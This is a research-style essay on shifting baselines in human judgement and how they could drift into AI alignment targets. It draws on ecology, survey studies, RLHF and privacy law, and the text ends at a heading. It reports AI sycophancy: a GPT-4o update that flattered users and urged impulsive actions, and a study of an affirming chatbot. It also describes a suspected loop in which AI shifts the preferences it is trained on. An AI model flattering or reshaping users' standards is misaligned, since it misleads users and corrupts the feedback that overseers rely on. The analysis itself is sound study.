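# Shifting baselines in human preferences and what AI should be aligned to

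## What a shifting baseline is and how it can enter an AI system's target

A shifting baseline is a gradual change in what people treat as normal, which leads them to miss or underestimate how much things have changed. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the problem in a 1995 essay, "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries". He observed that fishers and marine scientists tend to treat the stocks they found at the start of their careers as untouched, and judge later catches against them. The next generation does the same with a smaller stock. A species can therefore decline for centuries while each generation of experts notices only the decline that happened during its working life.

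The same problem may arise with AI, because developers train many AI systems on people's judgements of what is good. An alignment target is whatever developers train or instruct a system to satisfy, such as people's present preferences or a written set of principles. If AI use changes what people are used to, their judgements may change too, and a system that satisfies those judgements could preserve conditions that the same people, or their parents, would once have called a loss.

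### Baselines and forgetting

A baseline is the state of affairs a person treats as normal when judging whether things are good or bad, better or worse. People can lose an earlier baseline in two ways. In generational amnesia, younger people never learn of conditions that older people knew. In personal amnesia, people forget conditions they experienced themselves. For example, a sixty-year-old diver may sincerely remember a bleached reef as always having been that colour. Earlier conditions can still be learned by asking older people, unless they have forgotten too, in which case only records will help.

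Ecologists have studied shifting baselines the longest. Soga and Gaston review the field in *Shifting baseline syndrome*, including surveys in which younger fishers and villagers report less decline than older ones. They trace the syndrome to people's loss of contact and familiarity with nature, and to missing data. Most European wildlife monitoring schemes, for example, began late in the twentieth century, after human impacts had already passed half their current size.

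One of their cases resembles the AI problem because it concerns an official target. The Dogger Bank is a stretch of the North Sea that the European Union has considered for special protection. Historical records show that people were exploiting it before the sixteenth century and that its fish declined over a long period, yet planners based the conservation targets only on present-day data. A manager could fully meet such a target and leave the area as depleted as it was when the planners measured it.

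A baseline can also shift when people get used to more of something. In north-central Arizona, a century without natural fires has made the pine forests unusually dense. People living near them were less willing than others to accept thinning. The researchers who surveyed them inferred that these residents had grown used to crowded forests and no longer saw a properly thinned one as healthy.

### A worked example

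Suppose the quality of something starts at 100 and falls by 8% during each cohort's time, and that people object only if they see it fall by more than 10% from where it was when they started.

| Cohort | Quality at its start | Quality at its end | Loss it sees | Loss since the first cohort began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 92.0 | 8% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 92.0 | 84.6 | 8% | 15.4% |
| 3 | 84.6 | 77.9 | 8% | 22.1% |
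| 4 | 77.9 | 71.6 | 8% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 71.6 | 65.9 | 8% | 34.1% |

After five cohorts, about a third of the quality is gone (0.92^5 = 0.66) and nobody has objected, even though nobody has become more tolerant. All five cohorts correctly applied the same 10% rule to different starting points.

No cohort complains because each one forgets the previous cohort's baseline. If the second cohort had inherited the first's baseline, it would have seen a loss of 15.4% and complained. Personal amnesia allows a larger loss within a single cohort. If people reset their baseline once, halfway through, each half can lose up to 10% without protest, so one cohort can accept a fall of 19%. Improvements can go unnoticed in the same way. If quality rose by 8% per cohort, the fifth would end up 47% better off than the first had been at its start, and no cohort would have seen a gain above 10%. Soga and Gaston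 call this "lifting baselines".

The example is simplified in ways that favor the theory. It treats quality as a single number that everyone would measure the same way, and it assumes that cohorts never talk to each other. In reality, grandparents often tell younger people that things have got worse, though they are sometimes wrong.

### Changed beliefs and changed yardsticks

The later cohorts in the table are missing information about the past. If the fifth cohort saw the first cohort's records, it should object under its own rule. But people's answers can also change when they remember the past accurately.

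Health researchers encountered this problem when patients with life-threatening illnesses reported a stable or even improving quality of life. In *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, Sprangers and Schwartz (1999) proposed that this was partly due to "response shift". Response shift occurs when a person's answers change because their internal standard, priorities or understanding of the question has changed, rather than their condition.

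- A moved internal standard: a tenant rates the noise of a street at 7 out of 10, spends a year living next to a building site, moves back and rates the same street at 4.
- Changed priorities: an employee is content with a well-paid job that takes up the evenings. After the birth of a child, the same job with the same pay and hours gets a much lower mark.
- A changed understanding of the question: asked "are you healthy?", a student thinks of illness and says yes. Ten years later the same person counts sleep and mood as part of health, and says no with a body in much the same state.

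None of these people is mistaken about the past. If a tenant insisted that the street had always been quiet, an old sound measurement could show that this was false. But the tenant who now says 4 has made no claim that a measurement could correct, and may agree that the street is exactly as loud as before.

Anyone comparing ratings from two dates therefore has to ask which of these changes took place, because the ratings alone do not show it. A false belief about the past is an error that evidence can correct. A change of priorities may be an improvement, a deterioration or neither, and records alone are not enough to decide which. If people's understanding of the question has changed, the ratings are answers to two different questions, and the difference between them means little.

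### How judgements become a target

Developers often cannot write down what makes an answer good, so they ask people to choose between answers. The best-known way to use those choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preference data, typically by showing someone two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and use it to train a reward model, which scores answers. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them in place of the people who made the choices, and developers adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

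A common form of reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. If one leads by a point, its probability is about 73%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding five points to both doesn't change it.

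A rater who becomes stricter about everything by the same amount still makes the same choices between answers, so comparison data do not show the change. If the rater starts to give more weight to warmth and less to accuracy, their choices change, and so does the reward model trained on them. The same happens if the rater's standard shifts on only one quality, such as how blunt an answer can be before it seems rude. A general rise or fall in the rater's standard affects the system only through absolute judgements, such as a thumbs-up, a mark out of five, or a label saying that an answer is acceptable.

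RLHF is now one of several methods in the training process. Lambert places it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the form of a helpful reply, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics. Preference training mostly governs style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Through preference training, a drift in human standards could well affect how much a model flatters, hedges or pads its answers, but it will not cause errors in arithmetic.

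Some methods do not use a reward model. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on preference pairs. Constitutional approaches have the model criticise and revise its answers against a written charter. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that this makes the standard easier to audit and revise. A charter does not change just because its readers' baselines shift, but the people who wrote it had baselines of their own.

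### The assumption of fixed preferences

RLHF and direct preference optimisation both train on preferences recorded when the data was collected, and the deployed model does not update them. Tomašev and colleagues call the result a "static snapshot of preferences". In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object more broadly that matching a system to one person's rewards assumes that the person's preferences are static, complete and independent of context and other people. Once the preferences change, they argue, it becomes unclear what being aligned with that person means. Moral judgements raise the same difficulty, since what researchers treat as a person's moral preferences may be only the answers from a single session (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2025).

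Findings from psychology and economics, collected in *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), give plenty of reason to doubt that preferences are stable. Values differ between generations in ways that track economic security, people's goals change as they age, and after choosing between two options, people often come to value the chosen one more. People also express different preferences when they choose between options than when they rate or price them.

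The usual method's assumption does little harm when the task is narrow and the data is recent. What counts as a faithful summary of a news article, for example, has probably not changed much since last year. The harm grows as systems become broader and developers rely on the data for longer.

The assumption also combines two claims that can fail separately. The first is that preferences do not change between data collection and use. If they do, the model becomes outdated, and the obvious remedy is to collect new ratings. The second is that the system does not itself change preferences. If it does, the new ratings already reflect some of its influence, and collecting them brings that influence into the target. Tomašev and colleagues worry mainly about lock-in, in which systems tie people to values they would otherwise have outgrown. Pauly's problem is the opposite, a target that shifts along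 with the people who set it.

### The suspected loop

If the system does move preferences, the influence can travel in a circle:

1. AI changes the environment, meaning what people read, hear and receive help with.
2. The changed environment moves people's standards.
3. The moved standards shape the ratings people give.
4. The ratings train the next system, which changes the environment again.

Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to affirm a user's views or conduct whether or not that is warranted, shows how this might happen. Assistants might agree with people more than friends and colleagues do, and people might get used to it, so that ordinary disagreement starts to feel harsh. They might then give lower ratings to candid answers they would once have welcomed, and the next assistant, trained on those ratings, would agree a little more. This sequence is plausible, but each of its four steps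 needs its own evidence.

Others have described similar feedback loops. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes the general case, in which a model's output influences behaviour that later enters the training data. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) applies it to language models that keep learning from human preferences while influencing them. In ecology, Soga and Gaston argue that people who tolerate a degraded environment have less motive to stop further degradation, which then lowers the baseline again. These accounts make the loop worth investigating, but they do not establish that it is operating in AI systems now.

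Step 1 requires that AI changes people's surroundings. A large volume of AI output is not enough to show this, since people might ignore it or might have seen similar material without AI. Only comparisons between people with and without AI, ideally in randomised trials, can show whether AI has made a difference.

Votes on Chatbot Arena provide suggestive evidence for step 2. On this public website, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. Over the whole period, 17.1% of votes were "both are bad". For the same pair, that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among returning voters, by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers who arrived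 later were harsher on their first recorded vote, much as Pauly's young scientists began from a later starting point.

The Arena data cannot establish that better models raised people's expectations, though that is the natural explanation. The average quality of the models on the site rose almost linearly over time, so its effect cannot be separated from that of anything else that grew over the same months. It is also impossible to tell from a vote whether someone had a higher threshold or examined the same answer more closely. Moreover, standards rose in these data, whereas a loss would be hidden if standards fell as people's surroundings got worse. Theories of adaptation also predict such a fall, but the Arena data do not test it.

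The same votes complicate step 3. In 2024 "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that did pick a winner showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). This is what one would expect if people had become stricter about all answers. A developer who trained only on comparisons would have picked up little of this drift. Chen and colleagues note, however, that training data mix absolute and comparative judgements, and that an overall share can conceal opposite changes in individual pairs. The sycophancy story still lacks evidence on whether long use of AI changes which of two answers people choose when one is candid and the other flattering.

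Step 4 is the best documented because developers deliberately train on ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's own account, shows how strongly ratings can affect a model's behavior. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Small-scale tests before launch had suggested that users liked it, though some expert testers had said it felt slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. It believes that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift.

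That episode supports step 4 but not step 2, because nothing in it suggests that users' standards had shifted beforehand. People may have liked agreement all along. It also shows that the cycle is not automatic, since people choose which signals to use for the next system, set their weights and can reverse a release.

Even if all four steps hold, the effect may be small. Suppose the outputs change, and each full turn of the loop then adds a further change g times as large as the last. If g is one half, the later turns add a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the initial change, and the total settles at twice the initial change. If g is 1 or more, the change keeps growing. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that such a loop can run to an extreme or settle down, depending on how much outside data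 developers mix into training. However, their model assumes that preferences drift towards AI output and does not measure the drift. Neither the Arena votes nor OpenAI's account provides a value for g.

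## Testing whether people's standards have shifted

The suspected loop depends on its second step, in which a changed environment moves people's standards. Someone who says people used to expect better may misremember, so their word is not enough. Researchers can check in three main ways, by comparing people of different ages, comparing memories with records, or asking the same question again years later.

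### What each design can show

Comparing age groups takes only one survey, but that survey cannot show whether the population's standard is shifting. Suppose that in 2026 seventy-year-olds say a healthy stretch of river holds 80 trout, and thirty-year-olds say 60. Each generation may keep the standard it formed when young, in which case the population's standard is falling and will keep falling as the older generation dies. Or people may raise their figure as they age. In that case, a survey in 1986 would have found the same 80 and 60, today's thirty-year-olds will say 80 in 2066, and the population's standard is not changing.

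Old fish counts would help. If they show that the river held 80 trout when the older group was young, the younger group doesn't know how many there used to be. If they show 60, the older group is misremembering. But counts cannot show what people would accept. A young angler may know that there used to be 80 trout and still be content with 60.

Researchers can observe a change as it happens only by questioning people repeatedly. If they follow the same people, they can catch personal amnesia, such as an angler who said 80 in 2006 and now insists that 60 was always normal. If they draw a new sample each time, they can see the population's standards shift but not which people changed their minds. In both cases, the question has to mean the same thing each time. The best safeguard is to have people judge something that cannot have changed, such as a photograph or a saved chatbot answer. The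 fixed model versions in the Chatbot Arena data served a similar purpose.

### Comparisons between age groups

Most of the evidence on shifting baselines comes from single surveys. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) brings together 73 studies from 30 countries, with 77 separate measures. In March 2023, Soga and Gaston searched for studies that related people's environmental baselines to their age or to their years of experience in work such as fishing. They left out studies that measured only support for environmental action, since a person can know how much has been lost and still not want to pay to restore it.

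For each measure they recorded whether older or younger people held the higher baseline.

| Subject | Older people higher | Unclear or conflicting | Younger people higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 24 | 11 | 7 |
| Natural resource depletion, mainly fish | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental degradation | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Biodiversity loss | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| All 77 measures | 55 | 13 | 9 |

Older people held the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures with clear results, or 86% (95% confidence interval 75% to 93%). If age made no difference, a split this uneven would very rarely occur by chance. The same pattern appeared in poor, middle-income and rich countries. Counting all 13 unclear results against the theory lowers the share to 71%.

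These percentages measure only how often the difference went in one direction. The studies were too different to pool, so Soga and Gaston counted each measure as one vote, regardless of how many people took part or how large or statistically certain the difference was. Where researchers measured the size of the difference, it varied widely. In one Alaskan study, the share of people who thought their water had become worse and scarcer was over 70% lower among younger generations than older ones, while other studies found almost no difference.

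Publication bias may also have inflated the count. Fisheries researchers often set out to find an age difference, and those who found none may not have published. That could help explain why 22 of the 23 results on resource depletion agree, although a steep fall in fish stocks would explain it too.

All 73 studies questioned people at a single point in time, so none can distinguish between the two stories about the river. Some also measured baselines indirectly, by asking how much change people had noticed. An older farmer may report more warming than a younger one because the older farmer is describing fifty years and the younger one ten, and the two might still agree on what a good summer is.

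Older people may also remember a decline that did not happen. Soga and Gaston doubt that this had a strong effect, because almost all the studies took place where the environment really was deteriorating. People there are probably right that things got worse, but they could still exaggerate how much, and most of the studies gave too little detail about past conditions to check this.

Finally, 60 of the 77 measures came from people such as farmers and fishers, who earn their living from the resource in question. It is unclear how far their answers apply to people who rate chatbots.

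### Memories checked against bird counts

Long-term bird records let researchers in Britain check how accurately people remember the past. Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009) reports that Sarah Papworth and colleagues asked 50 residents of Cherry Burton, a Yorkshire village, to name the three most common birds there in 2006 and twenty years earlier. Older residents did better on the past, but young and old did equally well on the present, so it is unlikely that the older residents simply knew more about birds. Residents who thought nothing had changed tended to name birds that are common now, as one would expect from personal amnesia.

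It was a small test, though. The correct answers for the earlier date were wood pigeon, feral pigeon and starling, and the only difference in 2006 was that blackbird replaced feral pigeon.

Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, asked 330 members of the British public similar questions about ten species. Older participants again gave accounts of the past that agreed better with the records, and they were also more likely to see a need for conservation action for three declining species. This evidence is somewhat closer to preferences because it connects what people know about the past with what they want done. But the connection is only a correlation, and older people might care more about garden birds for other reasons.

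Knowledge and experience matter as well as age. Lizzie Jones, who led that study, combined British and Finnish answers in her doctoral thesis, *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2021). People who recognised more species, or had watched birds for longer, tended to agree better with the records on how common each species was. A keen young birdwatcher may therefore have a more accurate baseline than an older neighbour who pays no attention to birds.

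The thesis also contains a null result from Jones and colleagues' interviews with 44 professionals and volunteers who managed, monitored or set targets for birds in England. For each of six species, they asked about the current number of birds, the maximum number and the number to aim for. More and less experienced people did not differ significantly on any of the three, for any species. A sample of 44 could easily miss a small difference, but the researchers calculated that any effect a larger sample might detect would be too small to matter much in practice. Experience did affect how urgently people thought some species needed help. The pattern suggested generational amnesia for only one species, and its baseline had risen.

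Managers may escape the shift because they work with records, which would be encouraging for anyone who wants to hold an AI system to a written standard. But records protect a target only as far back as they go, which was the problem at the Dogger Bank. The sample may also have been too uniform to reveal a shift. Elsewhere in the thesis, Jones found that a sample with a narrow range of experience may need to be up to 45% larger to detect the same effect.

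### How quickly the unusual becomes normal

A baseline can shift much faster than one generation replaces another. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts about weather and compared the temperature with that county's average for the same week in 1981–1990. People posted more about the weather when cold weeks were unusually cold and when hot, humid weeks were unusually hot. But where the same unusual temperatures had recurred for about five years, people no longer remarked on them.

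The researchers inferred that people judge the weather against that of two to eight years earlier, with the most recent of those years counting most. In symbols, the baseline in year y is

B(y) = w₂T(y−2) + w₃T(y−3) + … + w₈T(y−8),

where T is the temperature in a given year and the weights w add up to 1.

A baseline of this kind lags only slightly behind any steady change. Suppose the temperature rises by 0.05°C a year and the seven weights are equal. The baseline is then five years old on average, so each year feels 5 × 0.05 = 0.25°C too warm. After eighty years the climate has warmed by 4°C, but the weather still feels only 0.25°C too warm. Moore and colleagues give recent years more weight, so the gap they estimate is even smaller. They applied their baseline to projections for a century of high emissions, and in 26% of years the weather was cooler than people would have expected.

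To check whether people had stopped commenting because the temperatures no longer bothered them, the researchers used software to score the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years of repetition, so people had stopped talking about something that continued to make them feel worse. A developer who judges an AI system by how often users complain could make the serious mistake of overlooking harm that continues after complaints fade.

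The Twitter evidence has limits. Moore and colleagues followed counties rather than individuals, and their results were less precise for hot weather than for cold. A post about the weather also suggests that the writer finds it surprising, but does not show what weather they would choose.

Laboratory experiments come closer to measuring the standard itself. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the second group, that share fell after the first 200 trials, eventually to 6%. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue. The first group judged the dots as it had at the start.

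The same thing happened when participants judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were ethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants began to reject ambiguous ones they would have approved before. Since the colours, faces and proposals themselves did not change, the participants' judgement must have changed.

Students still showed the effect when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become less common or asked them to be consistent. A $10 prize for the five most consistent students weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

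In these cases people's concept of a problem grew as the problem became rarer. The loss that concerns alignment would require the reverse, with people ceasing to count mild cases of something bad as it becomes common. Levari and colleagues also found that when blue dots became more common, students called fewer of the ambiguous ones blue. If flattery works the same way, users who encounter it more often will become less likely to recognise it. But this version of the experiment used only dots and had just 22 participants, all students.

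Other work on perception makes the direction of a shift in standards harder to predict. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that research on visual search, in which people look for a target among other items, mostly finds the opposite effect. When targets are rare, people become more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target and miss a larger share of the targets. So a developer who knows that flattery has become more common cannot assume which way raters' judgements have moved, and has to measure the shift on the rating task itself.

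### When people perceive a decline that did not happen

People can also believe in a loss that never happened. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 questions that pollsters asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether people's morality had changed. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said it had got worse. They were about as likely to say so at the end of that period as at the beginning. Surveys in 59 other countries gave similar results.

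The researchers then examined 107 questions about the present that pollsters had asked at least twice, ten or more years apart. Respondents were asked, for example, whether they had been mugged in the past year, had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue, or had been treated with respect the day before. About 4.5 million Americans answered between 1965 and 2020. If morality had been declining for decades, their answers should have got worse, but they barely changed. The year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation on average.

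A shifting baseline could also produce steady answers. If people became ruder and everyone's expectations of courtesy fell at the same pace, just as many people would say that others had treated them with respect. Mastroianni and Gilbert consider a version of this objection, with the example of Los Angeles residents who might have called the traffic "heavy" in both 1942 and 2022. They reply that most of their questions concern specific acts, and that words like "stranger" and "line" have surely not changed their meaning. This reply works well for the questions about muggings and queues but less well for the one about respect. Similarly, in surveys about AI, "How often did the assistant tell you that you were wrong?" is a safer question to repeat over the years than "Was the assistant honest?"

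If morality did not decline, people's belief that it did needs an explanation. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear mostly bad things about strangers, and that bad memories fade faster than good ones, so the present looks worse than the past. Consistent with this account, respondents thought that the people they knew personally had improved, and that the general decline had begun around the time they were born. On average, they rated people's morality at 5.14 for twenty years before their own birth, 5.13 for the year of their birth and 4.27 for 2021.

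This research weakens the evidence from comparisons between age groups. Older respondents reported more total moral decline than younger ones because they were looking back over a longer period, but they reported no more decline per year. Older people can therefore report a larger loss even when there was no loss. The bird studies are more convincing because independent records supported the older participants' accounts.

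People's sense of change still has some value, however. Many respondents recognised progress on specific subjects: 59% said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, and 51% said the same of people with physical disabilities.

### Privacy law and what people expect

American privacy law has long faced a version of the alignment problem. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution restricts police searches, and since *Katz v. United States* in 1967, courts have asked whether the police intruded on an expectation of privacy "that society is prepared to recognize as 'reasonable'". If surveillance spreads and people come to expect it, the law may protect them less, even though nobody decided that it should.

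The Supreme Court illustrated this danger in 1979 by imagining the government announcing on television that officers could now enter any home without a warrant. People might then stop expecting privacy at home, and a court that looked only at their expectations would find nothing to protect. The Court said that judges in such a case would have to ask what people ought to be able to expect.

Kugler and Strahilevitz (2017), in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, tested whether people's expectations of privacy follow the law. In June 2014, the Supreme Court ruled in *Riley v. California* that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The ruling was unanimous, surprising and widely reported, so it had a good chance of changing minds. The researchers surveyed 700 to 1,400 American adults on each of four occasions. In the table, higher numbers mean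 that people expected more privacy.

| | Two weeks before | One week after | One year after | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone searches on arrest (scale of 1 to 5) | 2.79 | 3.00 | 2.74 | 2.78 |
| Share of phone searches thought to need a warrant | 66% | 72% | 66% | 65% |
| Physical searches on arrest (scale of 1 to 5) | 2.31 | 2.41 | 2.34 | 2.40 |
| Police switching on a laptop's webcam remotely (scale of 1 to 5) | 4.03 | 4.02 | 3.87 | 3.75 |

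Expectations about phones rose by about a fifth of a point just after the ruling, and only among the 40% of people who had heard of it. A year later, the increase had disappeared. Expectations about physical searches, which the ruling did not cover, served as a control and did not change significantly. Kugler and Strahilevitz conclude that the supposed circularity is a myth.

Their surveys show that one famous ruling had no lasting effect, but they are less reassuring about slow erosion. The ruling gave people more privacy, whereas the usual fear is that they will get used to less. Most people are also never arrested, so they could only read about the new rule. Unusual weather, which people live through year after year, did change what they treated as normal. Repeated experience may shift baselines more than announcements do, though neither study tested this.

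The webcam answers also show that expectations can fall within two years. Expectations about facial recognition at sports events and about police obtaining emails from internet providers also fell within two years. These declines came too late for the ruling to have caused them, and the surveys do not show what did.

The researchers asked two questions about each search on arrest because "expect" is ambiguous. Someone may expect the police to search a phone while believing the police have no right to do so. The type of crime in the scenario affected what people expected to happen but not whether they thought a warrant was necessary, which suggests that some respondents were predicting what the police would bother to do. "Normal" is ambiguous too, since it can mean usual or acceptable.

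The legal test refers to society's expectations, but few courts have embraced empirical research on privacy, according to Scott-Hayward and Fradella (2025), who examined how lawyers cite this research in their briefs and how courts respond. Without such research, judges have to rely on their own sense of what people expect, and their baselines can shift too.

### A checklist for calling a shift established

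Suppose a developer suspects that regular chatbot users now find frank criticism harsher than they once did. The conditions below would justify saying that their standard has shifted. Showing that AI caused the shift would take other evidence, such as randomised trials of AI use.

1. People judge the same material at each date. The developer could save several hundred answers, some frank and some flattering, and have people rate them again later. The Arena votes come close to this, but visitors there write their own prompts, so the answers varied even when the models did not.
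2. There are at least two dates, and some of the same people take part in both. A difference between age groups on a single date is a reason to investigate further.
3. The change lasts. A third round, a year or more later, would catch a temporary reaction like the one to the phone ruling.
4. The questions separate what people think is usual from what they find acceptable, and refer to specific acts wherever possible.
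5. Ratings of something unrelated stay the same. If people have also become harsher about spelling mistakes, they may have become stricter about everything, and the change is not specific to frankness.
6. Claims about the past rest on records made at the time. If the developer says that users once welcomed criticism, there should be old ratings to support it, because recollections may be mistaken.
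7. The sample is large enough for a null result to mean something. Suppose the share of people who prefer the frank answer falls from 55% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 1,560 people at each date, each making one choice. The developer should report the size of any change, and should publish the result even if there was none.

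## Testing whether AI use caused the shift

A developer could meet every condition on that checklist and still not know why users now find frank criticism harsher than they used to. Chatbots might have changed their standard, but so might a new style of feedback at work or getting older. To find the cause, the developer needs to estimate how harsh the same people would find the criticism if they hadn't used chatbots.

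### What a before-and-after comparison misses

Suppose 500 people begin asking a chatbot for personal advice, and three weeks later their average satisfaction with their friends has fallen from 5.7 to 5.5 on a 7-point scale. The chatbot may not have caused the drop. People often seek advice when their lives are unsettled, so their satisfaction might have changed in those three weeks anyway. Answers also change for temporary reasons. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that hunger, scarcity and mental load alter what people want, and that the wording and order of questions alter what they report. Rating their friendships every week may also lead people to notice faults in them.

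For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks, while a comparison group gave them up for one day. Two weeks after the break, both groups reported less problematic AI use than at the start, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Without the comparison group, the researchers could easily have credited the whole improvement to the break.

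The comparison is fair only if the groups were alike at the start. Randomly assigning people to use the chatbot makes the groups alike on average in age, loneliness and other traits, including those nobody measured. People who choose to use chatbots may differ from those who don't. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which those who used AI as a friend were lonelier. The Gallup researchers warned that they could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both.

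The choice of comparison group also matters. If users of one chatbot end up less satisfied than users of another, the first chatbot may have lowered satisfaction or the second may have raised it. A group without AI can settle this, because it shows how people's preferences would have changed had the AI system taken no action (their "natural evolution"). Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, similarly distinguish language change attributable to machines from change that would have occurred anyway.

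Finally, researchers need to ask people again after they have stopped using the chatbot. An ordinary voice sounds faint for a while after a loud concert, even though the listener's idea of a normal voice hasn't changed. If people find their friends disappointing only on days when they also talk to a flattering chatbot, that is the same kind of contrast. If they still find their friends disappointing months after they stop, the baseline has probably moved.

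### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

The most direct test so far concerns sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 American adults. The sycophantic chatbot affirmed whatever view the user expressed, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a third, used in two of the studies, challenged the user.

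| Study | People | What they did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 228 | Rated how much they would value different kinds of support from a close person or from AI | They wanted more understanding (d = 0.77) and more validation (d = 0.64) from the person |
| 2 | 391 | Discussed a personal problem with the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot | They rated the sycophantic one higher for understanding (d = 0.54) and validation (d = 0.73), but not for practical advice |
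| 3 | 592 | Did the same, then predicted how a talk with a friend, relative or partner would go | After the sycophantic chatbot, they expected to need more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and felt they had already talked enough (d = 0.27) |
| 4 | 1,364 | Had 12 conversations over three weeks with one of the three chatbots, or had none | The sycophantic group was less satisfied with its social contact than the neutral group (d = 0.26) |
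| 5 | 500 | Tried all three chatbots briefly and chose one to continue with | 54.6% chose the sycophantic one |

Here d is the difference between the two group averages, divided by the standard deviation. A d of 0.18 is small: if you draw one person at random from each group, the one who talked to the sycophantic chatbot will expect to need more effort than the other about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbots made no difference.

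In the three-week study, average satisfaction was 5.51 on a 7-point scale in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The gap is the same as if about one person in five had rated their social life a point lower and everyone else had given the same answer. Ibrahim and colleagues calculated d from the spread of people's averages over the whole period. Those averages vary less than single answers, so a one-off survey would give a smaller d for the same 0.19 points. The researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure. They found no significant difference between the groups on the main outcomes they had chosen for the whole period, including how well people felt understood by other humans.

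The groups did differ on one main outcome. Each week, participants reported how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assigned chatbot and from people close to them. They still favoured people, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one. This may not mean that three weeks of flattery changed whom people wanted to turn to. The difference appeared early and then persisted, so the later conversations may have added little. The two groups were also rating different chatbots, so participants may have liked the sycophantic one more from the start, with no change in what they wanted from an adviser.

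The weekly answers also cannot be compared with those from before the study, because the opening survey asked about "an AI chatbot" in general, while the weekly surveys asked about the particular chatbot each person had been using. For this reason, Ibrahim and colleagues left the opening answer out of their main analysis, though including it led to the same conclusion.

### The comparison with no AI

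Ibrahim and colleagues had a no-AI group but do not report its satisfaction score. That group took only the opening and closing surveys, and the satisfaction question was in the surveys that chatbot users took in between. It is therefore unclear which chatbot changed satisfaction, or in which direction. If people without AI would have scored 5.70, the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction and the neutral one had no effect. If they would have scored 5.51, the sycophantic chatbot had no effect and the neutral one raised satisfaction. If they would have scored 6, both chatbots lowered it.

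The comparison they do report mildly favours AI. The three chatbots did not differ in their effect on emotional well-being, but people who used any of them seemed to do slightly better than people who were assigned none. Ibrahim and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. The difference could also have little to do with AI, since the chatbot groups spent twelve sessions thinking through their problems while the no-AI group had nothing to do between surveys. Keeping a diary might have helped just as much. The researchers also describe nothing that would have stopped people in the no-AI group from using chatbots of their own.

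The trial does isolate the effect of affirmation. All three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone. Because language models tend to affirm users by default, the researchers passed the neutral chatbot's answers through the model a second time to remove leftover validation. The neutral chatbot was therefore less affirming than the underlying model would have been. The difference between 5.51 and 5.70 can help a developer decide whether to reduce sycophancy, but it does not measure the effect of using an ordinary assistant.

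### Did the standard move?

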